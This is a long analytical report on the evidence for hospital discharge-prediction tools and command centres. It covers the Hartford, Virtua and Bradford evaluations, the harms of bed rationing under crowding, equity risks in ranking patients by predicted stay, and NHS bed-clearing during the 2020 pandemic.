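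Researchers usually test this assumption by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends over several earlier periods. In this study, only 2021 predates the tool, because five units were already piloting it in early 2022. The saving is 0.57 days when measured from 2022 instead of 2021. Na and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call their analysis descriptive. They describe the reduction as significant but give no confidence interval.

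Hartford did not choose the units at random. It picked the second group of hospitals partly because they were keen to experiment, and the two groups of units ended up quite different. Five of the 12 comparison units treated only cardiology patients, compared with one of the 15 units using the tool. Another of the 15 mixed cardiology with general medicine. One hospital supplied four of the comparison units because it held no regular, structured patient reviews, and staff elsewhere used the predictions in those reviews. The method removes the effect of differences between the groups that stayed the same from 2021 to 2023, but not of differences that grew. If the hospital without structured reviews coped worse as it became busier, for example, its longer stays would add to the tool's estimated benefit.

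The units also shared staff and beds. Suppose a social worker covers two wards and only one of them uses green alerts. If she arranges care for patients with alerts first, their stays get shorter while patients on the other ward wait longer, and both changes make the tool look more effective. This could easily have happened at the largest hospital, where five units used the tool and four were in the comparison group. But some doctors on the comparison units also looked at the predictions, which could have made the tool seem less effective than it was.

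The analysis assigns each patient's whole stay to the unit that discharged them. With 402 beds and about 49,400 patients a year, the 15 units could hold each patient for an average of at most three days. The average stay was five days, so patients must have spent an average of about two days elsewhere. They may have spent that time in intensive care or boarding in the emergency department, which is included because the evaluation counts a stay from the admission order. A change in boarding at one hospital could therefore lengthen or shorten the recorded stays on its wards, regardless of how staff there used the predictions.

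Na and colleagues point out that a few very long stays can also change the average length of stay. In a group of 5,000 patients, ten people who each stay an extra 50 days raise the average by 0.1 days.

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, the published version of the study, estimates that the tool shortened stays by 0.63 days. It also reports that doctors began the administrative work of discharge earlier when they used the tool. Starting earlier could plausibly shorten stays without sending patients home less well, because insurers' authorisations and nursing home places take time to arrange. This makes it more likely that the tool had some real effect, but doesn't help show how large it was.

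The people who developed the tool also evaluated it. *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) reports that Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT professor who co-wrote the preprint, created a company with Hartford HealthCare to build such software. Hartford Business Journal's *Hartford HealthCare MIT professor launch startup aimed at reducing hospital stays* (2022) reported the announcement in June 2022, a month before the first of the 15 units fully adopted the tool. Bertsimas was to chair the company's board, according to Health News Hub's *New Data Analytics Can Predict Patient Outcomes and Improve Care*. These ties are a good reason to want an independent estimate, though they don't make the existing one wrong.

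Hartford has since given a smaller figure for its whole network. Daniel Kombert, its associate vice president of medical affairs, who also co-wrote the preprint, told Siwicki that overall length of stay had fallen by around 5% since before the tool. He attributed the fall to the predictions together with standardised daily reviews, discharge dates set by doctors, and a policy of basing doctors on particular units where possible. The evaluation's 0.67-day reduction is about 12% of the expected stay without the tool. The two figures cover different patients and periods, so both could be right. But the 5% is a before-and-after figure for several changes at once, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall is due to the model.

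### Did Hartford free any beds?

If the tool saved 0.67 days for each of the 49,424 patients who pass through the 15 units in a year, it saved about 33,000 bed-days, or 91 beds on an average day. Na and colleagues projected that this would be worth $55 million a year if the hospitals left the beds empty and $72 million if they filled them all with new patients. The published version lowers the range to $52–67 million.

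These sums come from multiplying the estimated saving by average costs and margins. The lower one values each day saved at the average daily cost, $1,661, although a patient's last day probably costs less than the first, when most of the tests and treatment take place. The higher one assumes that 6,649 extra patients arrive to fill the beds. The preprint doesn't report whether the hospitals admitted more patients, had more empty beds or kept fewer people boarding in the emergency department. A busy hospital would refill freed beds, so its occupancy would hardly change, but it could fairly easily check for more admissions or less boarding.

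### Were the earlier discharges safe?

Shorter stays are no improvement if more patients are readmitted. Na and colleagues report that patients discharged with a green alert had lower readmission rates than those discharged without one, by 3.07 percentage points within 30 days and 1.13 points within seven days. Readmission rates also fell almost in a straight line as the predicted chance of discharge rose.

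The comparison used discharges from January to April 2022, before the models went into production, although five units were already piloting the tool. It mainly shows that patients who are recovering well are more likely to leave soon and less likely to return. Their doctors would probably have sent most of them home on the same day without an alert. Judging safety requires data on patients who went home a night earlier because an alert prompted someone to ask why they were still there, and this comparison includes few or no such patients.

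The change of threshold makes this gap more important. If patients with a higher predicted chance of discharge are less likely to be readmitted, then lowering the threshold extended the alerts to patients more likely to return than those already flagged. The revised alert might still be safe, since doctors decide whether to discharge and can ignore it. Hartford could find out by comparing readmissions in the two groups of units before and after adoption, as it did for length of stay.

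The published abstract repeats the preprint's claim of fewer readmissions, with the same range for extra discharges and the same level of statistical significance. It gives no readmission rate for the period after launch.

### Before-and-after results elsewhere

Virtua Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, reports a large improvement, but on weaker evidence. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that waits until 18 hours after admission, then gives each patient an expected discharge date that it never updates. Staff see this date in the list they review on rounds, next to the date clinicians have entered. The developers trained the model to predict the geometric mean stay for patients in the same diagnosis group, a benchmark that a few very long stays affect less than they would an ordinary average.

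Between 2022 and 2023, when Virtua began using the model, the number of days patients spent in hospital beyond the benchmark fell by 13,883, or 19%, equivalent to about 38 beds. Mahyoub and colleagues say the model played a significant role. The change between two calendar years can't show this, because there was no comparison group and Virtua introduced other technology at the same time. The total also depends on how many patients the hospitals treated and how ill they were.

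The model was also less accurate in use than in testing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53% on past records and 44% on 52,885 patients between January 2023 and April 2024. The hospitals' previous practice of assuming a three-day stay for everyone had scored 18% in testing, so the model was still a clear improvement. The developers suggest that the live data differed from the training data, and that staff changed how they worked in response to the model. The second explanation would be an example of a forecast altering its own data.

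*Evaluating the Machine Learning Models in Predicting Intensive Care Unit Discharge* cites a similar result from an earlier study. In 2020, Levin and colleagues brought predictions from live records into ward rounds and found significantly shorter stays in certain units. The teams in those units may have made better use of the predictions, or the improvement may have been partly luck.

### Bradford's command centre

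Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital, opened its command centre in late 2019. Up to 30 managers and support staff face eight large screens that refresh every three minutes. The screens show how full the hospital is, how busy the emergency department is, which patients are waiting for transfers or getting worse, and which tasks are holding up discharges. Most of this is live information rather than a forecast, so the results are better evidence about central control of beds than about predictions, though companies often sell the two together.

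*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared Bradford with the nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield hospitals from January 2018 to August 2021. It used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to weekly figures and tests whether the figures shift when something changes. Bradford made several changes, including a programme to improve patient flow that began in July 2018, ten months before the first screens appeared. The table gives average weekly deaths in hospital and readmissions within 72 hours, both as percentages of emergency admissions.

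| Period at Bradford | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, comparison | Readmissions, Bradford | Readmissions, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change (January to June 2018) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Patient-flow programme (to April 2019) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Screens introduced (to November 2019) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Command centre open (to April 2021) | 1.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
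| Staff training resumed (to August 2021) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

After adjustment for existing trends and the pandemic, the death rate at Bradford was between 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points lower in the four later periods than in the first. This is not good evidence that the command centre reduced deaths, because the death rate at the comparison hospitals fell by between 1.3 and 3.1 points over the same periods, and the differences between the sites were not statistically significant. Bradford's death rate was only 1.5% at the start, so the 2.5-point fall must be relative to the rate that the statistical model projected for 2021.

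Readmissions look better for Bradford, because its rate improved relative to the comparison hospitals' in every period. Most of Bradford's own improvement came with the patient-flow programme, before there were any screens. Its rate then hardly changed for more than two years, while the rate at the comparison hospitals roughly doubled. As at Hartford, much of the apparent benefit comes from worsening figures elsewhere. The study doesn't establish whether the comparison hospitals' care declined or they changed how they recorded returning patients.

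Mebrahtu and colleagues then tested the technology alone, counting only the arrival of the screens and the opening of the command centre as changes. They found no significant effect on any of their safety measures. The estimated change in the death rate after the opening was −0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 0.4). For a hospital where about 1.5% of emergency patients die, that range includes both a substantial benefit and some harm, so the result is uncertain and doesn't prove that the screens had no effect. The rate of sepsis after surgery did not change significantly in either analysis.

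*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024), the final report of the same project, found no conclusive effect on patient flow. Its analysis of the technology alone also showed no significant difference before and after. The earlier paper had concluded that if flow didn't improve, better flow can't explain the fall in deaths. Most measures of data quality got worse after the centre opened, which the researchers put down to the pandemic.

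Two events make these null results hard to interpret. Covid-19 arrived about three months after the command centre opened, and both sites had to change how they worked. Late in the project, the researchers also learned that staff from the comparison site had visited Bradford and copied parts of its approach. If those parts worked, both sites would have improved, and comparing them would have hidden the benefit. The evaluation therefore can't rule out that the command centre helped, but it found no measurable gain in patient flow after almost two years of use.

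### What the staff said

The accounts of staff who worked with the command centre were much more positive than the quantitative results. The researchers spent 72 hours watching it in operation and interviewed 15 staff at Bradford and four at the comparison site. Staff felt more confident that they had the hospital under control, and many thought the centre had been invaluable in the pandemic. They credited the way they had adapted their work around the technology more than the technology itself. Johnson and colleagues recommend that other hospitals consider a command centre, and their summary for the public says Bradford's "does work", a judgement that depends on these accounts.

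Ward staff said they felt watched and feared that the central team would intervene in matters they considered their own responsibility. For example, the command centre might think a bed is going to waste when the charge nurse is holding it for a patient due back from surgery in an hour. *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management*, a 2026 paper on when hospitals should pool their beds, argues that a central count makes beds easier to see, but that a hospital can use them across units only if it has also settled who has the authority to assign them. A count of free beds also doesn't show whether the staff around a particular bed have the right skills for the patient.

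Data quality was a constant concern. The screens draw on the electronic record, which is only as current as its last entry. If a nurse on a busy ward discharges a patient at two but records it at four, the command centre shows the bed as full for those two hours. Staff often checked the screens against other systems, and what colleagues on the wards told them sometimes differed from the record. A forecast based on the same record would have the same errors, and staff could not check its predictions about tomorrow's patients by calling the wards.

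Patients who took part in the project supported the idea of a command centre but worried that individual needs might be overlooked.

### Command centres in North America

Hospitals in the United States and Canada have reported much larger benefits. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* (Grosman-Rimon, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects the published results. All four researchers work at Humber River Health in Toronto, which runs its own command centre.

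| Hospital | Reported change after opening a command centre |
|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Boarding of emergency patients waiting for medical beds fell from 9.7 to 6.3 hours; occupancy rose from 85% to 92% |
| Jefferson | Time from requesting a bed to assigning one fell from 153 to 105 minutes; ambulance diversions fell from 86 to 7 a month |
| Carilion Clinic | Average stay fell by 0.3 days; transfers from other hospitals rose by 19% |

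At Johns Hopkins, occupancy rose while patients waited less, as you would expect if staff filled each bed sooner after it became free.

Bradford's experience is a reason to be cautious about these numbers. If Mebrahtu and colleagues had looked only at Bradford, they would have reported a significant fall in deaths, but the comparison site showed otherwise. They say the early reports of success from other hospitals did not come from systematic studies. Hospitals often open a command centre together with new staff, new rules for assigning beds and more attention from senior managers, any of which could shorten waits. Hospitals whose centres made no difference also have less reason to publish.

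Grosman-Rimon and colleagues call the literature sparse and found evidence of better patient outcomes at only one hospital, Humber River. Its rate of harm was 2.2 per 100 patients, compared with 5.7 at other Ontario hospitals. *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres*, a survey of control centres for patient flow, also found little published information on their effects.

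The Bradford evaluation is more independent than most of this work. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, funded it, and most of the researchers came from universities. The team included people from the hospital and from a research institute in Bradford, but it published results that were unfavourable to the hospital.

### The missing trials

Unlike Hartford's, most discharge models are never deployed. Na and colleagues write that hospitals have deployed only a limited number of the models in the literature, and Mahyoub and colleagues say that most articles on machine learning in healthcare show no successful implementation. Neither paper gives a percentage.

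Most recent studies have not tested whether these systems shorten stays or free beds. Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, trained new models on two years of records from Oxfordshire and tested them on a third year, which measures accuracy but can't show whether anyone would go home sooner. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* tested ChatGPT and Gemini, two general-purpose AI models, on when patients should leave intensive care. The clinicians never saw the answers, so the answers could not have changed any patient's stay. Hiding predictions makes it possible to measure accuracy without the feedback that comes from acting on them, but it also makes it impossible to measure any benefit from acting on them.

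*Assessing an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool* describes a study of a 48-hour discharge tool in use at a large American teaching hospital. Researchers watched staff rounds on two medical units and interviewed doctors, social workers and managers. These methods can show whether staff look at a prediction and what they do next, which the Hartford estimate leaves largely unanswered, but they can't measure any days saved.

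The evidence from England's NHS is similar. The London and Oxford studies measured accuracy, and the government gave no figure for the faster treatment it credited to the national forecasting tool.

Searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no randomised trial of a discharge-prediction tool, though one may exist in a management or engineering journal that PubMed doesn't cover. Hospitals can run such trials of other prediction tools. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a stepped-wedge trial in which four South Korean hospitals all eventually switch to the AI system, in random order. Hospitals that haven't yet switched serve as the comparison, so a change that affects all four at once, like a wave of Covid-19, is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the software. The hospitals recruited patients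 from April 2025 to March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027.

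## Which patients are harmed when bed pressure decides who is admitted and who goes home?

When beds run short, much of the risk falls on patients whose doctors could reasonably decide either way. These patients are well enough to go home or to manage without intensive care, but would probably do better with the bed. Most of the evidence comes from studies of crowding, not of forecasting software. It is still relevant because a forecast of a full hospital puts staff under the same pressure hours or days earlier.

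Earlier notice can protect patients if managers use it to find extra nurses, but it can harm them if the forecast is wrong. In the Australian simulation, eight patients went home early at each alarm. The alarm threshold was an 85% predicted probability of crowding, so up to 15% of alarms could be false even with perfect calibration. With about 100 alarms a year, as many as 120 patients could leave early to relieve crowding that would not have happened. Staff who wait until the hospital is full avoid this mistake but have fewer options by then.

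### Leaving intensive care early

*An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2012) found that heart patients were likely to leave intensive care early when the unit was full, and that leaving early made them more likely to need intensive care again.

Comparing patients who left early with those who stayed would not show whether leaving early does harm, because doctors send the healthiest patients out first. Kc and Terwiesch therefore used the number of occupied beds as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Occupancy affects when a patient leaves, but presumably not how ill that patient was to begin with. But a full unit may also slow recovery directly, because patients share nurses and equipment. Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015) raise this objection in *ICU Admission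 Control* to earlier studies that relied on occupancy alone.

A patient who returns also uses some of the capacity that the early discharge freed. Suppose discharging a patient a day early raises the chance of a return by 5 percentage points, and a return occupies a bed for six days. The hospital gains one bed-day and loses 0.3 on average. For a sicker patient, the chance might rise by 20 points and the return might last eight days, so the hospital would lose an average of 1.6 bed-days to gain one. Kc and Terwiesch found that discharging less severely ill patients early freed capacity, but returns among the severely ill reduced the beds available at the busiest times.

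Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own data and found that a congested unit shortened the intensive care stays of planned surgery patients by 12% on average, but they found no such effect among medical patients admitted through the emergency department. A study of one group could therefore miss harm to the other.

### Missing out on an intensive care bed

Kim and colleagues mainly studied admission, using data on 70,133 patients who entered a medical service through the emergency department at 15 hospitals in one American health system. About 10% went straight to intensive care. The researchers called an intensive care unit busy when its occupancy an hour before the patient left the emergency department was above the 95th percentile for that unit. A busy unit cut a patient's likelihood of going to intensive care by 53% on average.

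They then used this variation to estimate how intensive care affects patients. Two patients with similar test results, diagnoses and ages might arrive on different days, one when the unit had room and one when it was full. To address the objection about shared nurses, Kim and colleagues also adjusted for how crowded each patient's wards were during the rest of the stay. They checked that patients did not arrive sicker at busy times, at least on the recorded measures.

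Patients who went to intensive care instead of a ward spent 33% less time in hospital, or 1.2 fewer nights. They were 77% less likely to need a later transfer up to intensive care. They were also 32% less likely to return to hospital within two weeks, although that estimate wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Without the instrumental variable, patients in intensive care appeared to have longer stays and more readmissions, because they were sicker in ways the data didn't record.

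Kim and colleagues found that admission to intensive care had no significant effect on deaths. Their method measures the benefit only for patients whose admission depended on how busy the unit was, and doctors told them that a full unit rarely kept out patients at high risk of death whom intensive care could save. The harm they detected was to lower-priority patients, who stayed in hospital longer or got worse on a ward.

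*Association among ICU congestion, ICU admission decision, and patient outcomes*, a later analysis of the same 70,133 cases, counted a unit as congested when more than 90% of its beds were full. By that definition, congestion reduced eligible patients' likelihood of admission by only 9%. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the earlier paper found much smaller effects or none when it used lower thresholds for a busy unit. Doctors seem to ration beds sharply only when very few are left. The later paper estimated that eliminating congestion's effect on admission would prevent about 7.5 readmissions and save 254 hospital days a year across the whole system. Those days amount to less than one bed in continuous use, so the total harm from this kind of rationing was small, even though some patients were harmed considerably.

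A forecast could extend rationing to hours when beds are still free. Doctors already hold back beds for sicker patients who may arrive later, and a prediction that the unit will be full by evening gives them a reason to refuse a borderline patient at noon. Whether this is sensible depends partly on how well anyone can judge who needs the bed.

Kim and colleagues simulated an admission rule designed to reduce readmissions and time in hospital for patients in a 21-bed unit. When the rule used only recorded information, it saved about $1.9 million a year compared with current practice but did worse on some outcomes. Adding information that doctors notice but the record omits, such as a patient's mental state, more than tripled the benefit. This is a good argument for letting doctors overrule a bed-allocation model, provided they do so because of such observations.

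### Going home from the emergency department

Patients can also not be admitted at all. Blom, Jonsson and colleagues (2014), in *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department*, analysed 118,668 visits over two years to a 420-bed hospital in Helsingborg, Sweden. Doctors admitted 31.5% of patients when occupancy was below 95%, and 28.7% when it was above 105%. Occupancy can exceed 100% because hospitals put extra patients in corridors and other temporary spaces.

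The odds of admission were 26% lower at the highest level of occupancy than at the lowest, after adjustment for age, main complaint, urgency and other factors. A patient with a 50% chance of admission at the lowest occupancy would have about a 43% chance at the highest. The adjustment did not include other illnesses or vital signs such as blood pressure, so some of the gap could reflect differences in the patients who came to the hospital.

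Blom and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Doctors may send home people who need a bed on crowded days, or they may admit people on quiet days who would be safe at home, exposing them to hospital infections and using up beds. The admission figures fit both explanations. If the first is right, more patients should make unplanned return visits after crowded days. Under the second, a forecast that makes doctors stricter about admissions could benefit some patients.

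The two Swedish hospitals in *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* did not show this pattern, perhaps because they were less crowded. Their average occupancy was 87%, whereas more than half of the Helsingborg visits took place at 95% or above. The Californian results also suggest that doctors change their decisions mainly when a unit is nearly full. Local habits could also explain the difference, so a hospital would have to check its own records for this pattern.

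Some patients get a bed on a ward belonging to another specialty, a practice called bedspacing. The nurses there may have little experience of the patient's illness. Linder, Winblad and Isaksson (2026), in *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, studied 234,325 adults with unplanned admissions to nine Swedish hospitals and found that diagnosis was among the most important influences on who was bedspaced.

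### When a department passes its safe limit

Crowding also affects patients who have a bed. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) looked for a level of occupancy beyond which more patients die. It used records from 2004 and 2005 on 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, each with one of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, bleeding in the gut, hip fracture needing a replacement, pneumonia or stroke.

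For each of a patient's first seven full days, the researchers used the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far to estimate the chance of death. They adjusted for the department, the patient's illnesses, the day of the stay and the time of year. They then fitted two straight lines, one for lower occupancy and one for higher, and estimated from the data where the lines met.

The lines met at 92.5% occupancy. About 17% of patients experienced occupancy above that level, and Kuntz and colleagues attribute one in seven of these patients' deaths to crowding. That comes to 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample, or roughly one extra death for every 180 patients exposed. They suggest that below 92.5%, managers can call in temporary staff or cancel operations and nurses can work harder, but that once those reserves run out, staff cut corners and make more mistakes under stress.

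Early discharge can bias this estimate in both directions. If doctors send the healthier patients home when a department fills up, those who remain are sicker on average, and the death rate rises even if crowding harms nobody. Kuntz and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical models, but that correction depends on assumptions about unrecorded illness. The study also counted only deaths in hospital, so its estimate of deaths from crowding leaves out anyone who went home too early and died there.

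A manager can't simply set a forecasting alarm at 92.5% of staffed beds, because Kuntz and colleagues had no reliable counts of staffed beds and measured occupancy against the department's busiest midnight on record instead. For a department that peaked at 40 patients, the limit would be 37, however many beds it officially had.

Other studies also connect crowding with deaths, but they place the danger at different levels:

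- *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* examined 102 Swiss general hospitals and gave each its own threshold, the 85th percentile of its use of capacity over the year. According to Niggli, in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, the research found that smaller hospitals reach their limit much earlier.
- *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* found that survival began to worsen when intensive care units across the country were about 70% full.
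- *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*, which covered Covid-19 patients in English intensive care, found that larger units saw bigger effects at extreme levels of occupancy.
- *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* compared English hospitals and found higher mortality where occupancy was higher. The effect was about a third as large as that of the number of doctors per bed.

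The pandemic studies may not apply to ordinary crowding, and the comparison of English hospitals can't separate the effect of full beds from the effects of other problems that full hospitals tend to have. Together, these studies make a general link between crowding and deaths more believable, but they don't support a single safe occupancy percentage for every hospital.

If the danger rises steeply above some limit, reducing the number of very crowded days matters more than lowering average occupancy. The response in the Australian simulation would then be worth more than its small effect on the average suggests. A steep rise also favours alternatives to early discharge. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that nearby hospitals could have avoided about a third of the deaths from crowding by pooling their beds. Moving a patient from an overfull department to one below its limit makes that patient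 safer without endangering the patients already there. Extra beds staffed only when needed would have cost 43% less than permanently staffed ones for the same reduction in deaths. Both measures need some warning, which a forecast can give.

A single hospital would struggle to tell whether its forecasts were causing or preventing deaths. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that detecting a rise in mortality from 5% to 5.5%, when 15% of patients are exposed, would require more than 85,000 high-risk patients. A hospital with a few thousand such patients a year could introduce a harmful discharge rule and see nothing unusual in its death rate.

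### Waiting and staying too long also do harm

A hospital that never discharged anyone early would harm other patients. While someone who is ready to leave occupies a ward bed, another patient may be boarding in the emergency department, waiting for a bed. *Increasing and sustaining discharges by noon*, an account of a 41-month improvement project, cites evidence that boarding leads to crowded emergency departments, where illness and deaths increase. Blom and colleagues cite work suggesting that crowding delays resuscitation.

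Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of boarding separately from the effect of not being admitted to intensive care. Longer boarding made some outcomes worse and had no significant effect on others. A simple comparison of outcomes by waiting time would have misled them, because staff move the sickest patients out of the emergency department first, which makes short waits look dangerous.

Patients who stay too long are also at risk. Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim, in *Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay*, note that longer stays are associated with more medical errors and hospital-acquired conditions. This must be partly because infections caught on the ward prolong stays. But a patient who spends an extra night waiting for a prescription is exposed to these risks for no medical benefit.

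The risk to patients therefore depends on which part of the stay staff shorten in response to a forecast. If the ward prepares medicines the day before, the patient can leave at 10 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. after the same amount of treatment. *Increasing and sustaining discharges by noon* reports mixed results from efforts to discharge patients earlier in the day, though two American programmes reduced both length of stay and readmissions. Shortening the treatment itself is riskier. *Length of stay in the emergency department*, a Swedish study, cites research that found more unplanned readmissions within 30 days when occupancy was above 95%, which is when staff have most reason to cut treatment short.

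### Weighing a readmission against a bed

Shi, Helm and colleagues (2021), in *Timing It Right*, treat discharge as a trade-off between these harms. Their tool recommends how many patients a hospital should discharge each day and which ones. It combines predictions of each patient's risk of readmission with the cost of congestion on the wards. A simplified version of the trade-off for one patient is:

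keep the patient another night if (fall in readmission risk from staying) × (cost of a readmission) is greater than the cost of using the bed tonight

Keeping a patient another night costs more as the hospital fills, because someone else is more likely to be waiting for the bed. Suppose a readmission costs $20,000, and another night in a bed costs $100 when the hospital is quiet and $500 when it is crowded.

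| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission risk if discharged today | 30% | 12% |
| Readmission risk if discharged tomorrow | 29% | 8% |
| Value of staying tonight | $200 | $800 |
| Decision on a quiet day | Stay | Stay |
| Decision on a crowded day | Go home | Stay |

On the crowded day, the rule sends home patient A, who is more than twice as likely as patient B to be readmitted. Another night in hospital would do little for A, who may have a chronic illness that brings frequent admissions. It would help B more, because B is still recovering. A hospital that ranked patients only by their risk of readmission would send B home instead and do more harm.

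Because today's discharges affect how many beds are free tomorrow, Shi and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when the future is uncertain. An exact solution would require tracking every patient's type and time in hospital, which is impractical, so they developed an approximation that a computer can solve quickly. They implemented the tool at a partner hospital, but the evidence for its benefits comes from simulation and comparing its recommendations with the hospital's past discharges.

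The hardest number to estimate is how much one more night lowers a patient's risk. Patients who stay longer are usually sicker, so in raw data extra nights can appear to cause readmissions. Hartford's readmission figures don't help, because most of the patients would have left on the same day anyway. An analyst needs to compare patients who stayed with similar patients who left early for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a sudden shortage of beds.

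The result also depends on whose losses the hospital counts. In the example, patient A takes on a slightly higher risk for the benefit of a stranger in the emergency department. That may be justified. Doctors already make such choices informally, and English hospitals did so on a huge scale when they emptied beds in March 2020. But if the $20,000 covers only the hospital's expenses, the rule leaves out the week of work a daughter misses to care for A, or a death at home without a readmission.

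### Who loses when priority follows predicted stay

Predictions can also determine who gets help leaving hospital. Analysts at University of Chicago Medicine were developing a model to identify patients likely to leave soon, so that case managers could help them first. Case managers arrange home care, transport and insurers' approvals, and making these arrangements for patients who were nearly ready to go home seemed an efficient way to free beds.

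*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) reports that the model became more accurate when the analysts included patients' postcodes (ZIP codes). But patients from poorer and mainly African American areas tended to stay longer, so the model would have given them lower priority for extra help. The hospital would have directed that help towards richer, mostly white patients, who probably needed it less. The analysts noticed the problem before the hospital used the model this way.

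The model correctly predicted that patients from some areas would stay longer. The harm came from the rule for using its predictions, which made a long expected stay a reason to delay help. If a patient is staying longer because nobody can arrange care at home, that rule delays help from the person who could solve the problem. The Oxford researchers' suggestion that staff first prepare the patients most likely to leave carries the same risk.

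Ghosh and colleagues compared 1,432,683 adult discharges from New York State hospitals in 2014, adjusting for age, insurance, diagnosis, other illnesses and the hospital itself. Among patients who went home, Black patients stayed an average of 5.23 days and white patients 4.98, a difference of about six hours. Patients from the poorest quarter of postcodes stayed 0.16 days longer than those from the richest. Length of stay did not differ significantly between Hispanic and white patients.

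Postcode and race were closely linked in these data. About 51% of Black patients lived in the poorest quarter of postcodes, compared with 15% of white patients. A model that includes postcode can therefore learn racial differences without being given patients' race. Removing postcode may not solve the problem, because insurance was also linked to race. About 30% of Black patients had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, compared with 10% of white patients.

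Six hours is a small difference, but assigning help by predicted length of stay can enlarge it. Suppose case managers can shorten a stay by half a day but have time for only half the patients. In an extreme case, they help everyone in the group that averages 4.98 days and nobody in the group that averages 5.23. The first group's average falls to 4.48 days, and the gap grows from 0.25 days to 0.75. Postcode would then be an even stronger predictor in a model retrained on those records, and the disadvantaged patients would get still lower priority.

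Among Medicaid patients who went home, white patients stayed longest, at 5.54 days, compared with 5.50 for Black patients and 5.35 for Hispanic patients. We can't tell from these figures whether the shorter stays reflect efficient care or patients leaving too soon. If patients left too soon, a model trained on these figures would predict early discharge for the same groups.

Missing diagnoses could cause a similar error. White patients in the New York data were older and had more recorded illnesses than Black patients, yet they had shorter stays. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that hospitals may under-record illness in minority patients. A model without race or postcode could then predict too short a stay for a sick patient with few recorded diagnoses. Dropping those variables would protect that patient from the ranking problem in Chicago but make her predicted discharge date less accurate.

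Bed pressure may also worsen existing bias. Relias Media's *Do Race and Ethnicity Affect the Likelihood of ICU Admission?* describes the concern that staff who are short of resources may rely more on conscious or unconscious prejudice. Homeless patients are among the hardest to discharge safely, but Ghosh and colleagues excluded them from their analysis because homelessness affects both how long patients stay and where they can go, and because the data had no postcodes for estimating their income.

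To settle these questions, a hospital has to record who received help from case managers, how long patients equally ready to leave waited for it, and what happened to them after they left, as well as check the model's accuracy. Accuracy isn't enough, even if it is equal for every group, because a hospital could have perfect predictions of length of stay and still use them to assign all its case managers to the patients who need them least. With these records, the hospital could try the opposite rule and send a case manager on the first day to patients with long predicted stays.

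## What happened when pandemic forecasts emptied hospital beds in 2020?

In March 2020, hospitals in England and New York cleared beds because epidemic models predicted many more Covid-19 patients than the hospitals could hold. This is the largest recorded case of forecasts steering discharges. The models simulated the spread of the virus through a population and estimated how many infected people would need a bed, whereas the Hartford and Oxford tools used machine learning on patients' records. The case is still relevant to those tools because officials moved patients to relieve a shortage that had been predicted but had not yet happened. Their response, together with lockdown, then changed the numbers needed to check the prediction.

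### From a worst case to a bed target

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published simulations of the epidemic in Great Britain. If nobody changed their behaviour, demand for critical care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart from others would still leave peak demand at about eight times the supply. In the simulations, only much tighter restrictions kept demand within capacity.

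The health service planned for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" based on work by the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The day after the Imperial paper appeared, NHS England sent hospitals a letter, *Important and urgent* (2020), asking them to free at least 30,000 of their 100,000 general and acute beds. Postponing planned surgery was meant to free 12,000 to 15,000 of them. Urgently discharging everyone medically fit to leave could free up to 15,000 more, occupied by patients who were awaiting discharge or had stayed over 21 days. The letter also included an invitation to a four-day exercise in which each day represented a week of the modelled epidemic, starting at week six.

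To speed up discharges, the government also paid the full cost of any support patients needed after leaving hospital, and emergency legislation stopped social care eligibility assessments from delaying their departure. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19* (2020) that officials expected the discharges to free at least 15,000 beds by 27 March.

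### How full were the hospitals?

The health service counted a bed as available for Covid if it was empty or already held a Covid patient. The number of available beds rose from 12,600 on 17 March to 53,700 on 12 April, but Covid patients never filled more than 29% of these beds. So on 12 April at most 15,600 held Covid patients and at least 38,000 were empty, more than a third of the 100,000 beds in NHS England's letter.

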